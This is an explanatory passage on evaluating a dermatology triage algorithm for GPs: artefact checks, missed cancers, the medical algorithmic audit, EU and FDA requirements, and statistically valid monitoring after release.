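Even a developer who had never thought of ink could have found a hint of the problem by cropping the photographs to the lesion. Cropping raised specificity to 97.2%, well above the figure for photographs without ink. This suggests that the surroundings affected the result even without ink, although cropping also makes the lesion larger in the picture. After a suspicious result, the developer could look for the cause by using the probes described for chest X-rays with the labels in *DermArtifactDB* (2026), which cover seven kinds of artefact, including hair, gel bubbles, rulers and ink.

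The British study includes a failure that the plan would probably have missed. The algorithm labelled three lesions as probable actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that sometimes becomes cancerous, but one was an invasive melanoma and two were basal cell carcinomas. These patients still saw a dermatologist promptly, but Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a hospital that gave this label a lower priority might have delayed them. To anticipate this, a tester would have to check how the hospital's booking rules treat the app's answer, as well as how the GP uses it.

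In the same study, the algorithm called four other cancers benign, and doctors who reviewed its answers caught them. A silent run half the study's size might include two such cases, but it would reveal them only if someone followed up the patients the app rated low risk. The published sensitivity of 95.3% covers only lesions that doctors biopsied, so it excludes any cancer that both the algorithm and the reviewer dismissed. The specificity of 21% is probably too low for lesions in general, because doctors rarely biopsy obviously harmless ones.

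### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues proposed a similar procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). Auditors consider how an algorithm could fail in a particular clinical task, map the parts of the system that could contribute to a failure, and anticipate the consequences. They then look for failures by studying errors without a fixed hypothesis, testing subgroups, and trying inputs chosen to cause mistakes. Liu and colleagues want developers and the hospitals that use the algorithm to share responsibility for the audit.

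The audit draws on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, the same three factors as in the app's scoring table. Engineers commonly rate each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. A failure with a severity of 10 and a likelihood of 2 then ranks equal to one with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 10 if both are equally hard to detect, although nobody has established that a severity of 10 is five times as bad as a severity of 2. Estimating probabilities and numbers of missed cancers instead avoids this problem and allows a comparison with the cost of each test, but the estimates are still guesses.

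The audit has advantages over a plan made once before release. A hospital can audit a product it has already bought, repeat the audit after an incident, and report the findings to the developer.

### What the law asks for

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as one normally would for an app like this. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they chose beforehand to suit the intended purpose. Article 10 requires data that reflect the setting in which the system will be used, and Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring after release. The Act does not specify which stress tests to run or what sensitivity is acceptable, so a developer would still need something like the scoring table.

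These duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Regardless of the delay, the EU's medical-device rules already require clinical evidence for the app's intended purpose.

Homeyer and colleagues describe testing on relevant subsets of patients as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a device that helps GPs assess suspicious lesions by measuring reflected light. It required the manufacturer to test the device further after release in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that developers of AI devices report results by subgroup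 and describe how they will monitor performance. Draft guidance does not bind developers, and neither this draft nor the EU Act requires them to set aside time to look for failures that nobody has listed.

### Monitoring after release

Only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They propose treating monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with stated error rates. If M₀ is the model's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest acceptable fall, the monitor tests

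H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

The test raises an alarm only when the data are hard to reconcile with H₀. Clinicians should choose τ, because it represents how much harm is tolerable.

Suppose the app's M₀ is a sensitivity of 90% and its τ is five percentage points. Detecting a fall to 70% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 42 cancers, or seven weeks of use. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 340 cancers, or nearly 14 months. Both would take longer in practice, because nobody knows the app missed a cancer until someone diagnoses it.

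Checking a random sample of "low risk" answers is an inefficient way to find missed cancers early. The app would give about 6,800 of these answers a year, 30 of them for lesions that are cancers, so a 5% sample would include only one or two missed cancers. The developer could instead ask dermatologists to review lesions that score just below the referral threshold, and compare all low-risk answers with pathology records a year later.

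Changes in the data can give an earlier warning, because the developer can detect them without diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for such changes first, then testing performance if one appears. The app refers about 32% of lesions. With 830 lesions a month, this share varies by about 1.6 points through chance, so a jump to 38% after a software update would stand out within a month.

But a stable referral rate would be poor evidence that the app still detects cancer. Because cancers are rare, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would lower the share of lesions referred by only 0.9 percentage points. The developer should therefore test sensitivity on a fixed schedule, whether or not the inputs have changed.

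Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms when many monitors run at once, which matters if the developer tracks every phone model and skin-tone group.

The developer should decide before release how to respond to each alarm. For example, if an alarm suggests that sensitivity has fallen, the app could stop giving "low risk" answers while dermatologists review recent cases. GPs would then have to judge more lesions without the app, but they would no longer decide against a referral because of a "low risk" answer.
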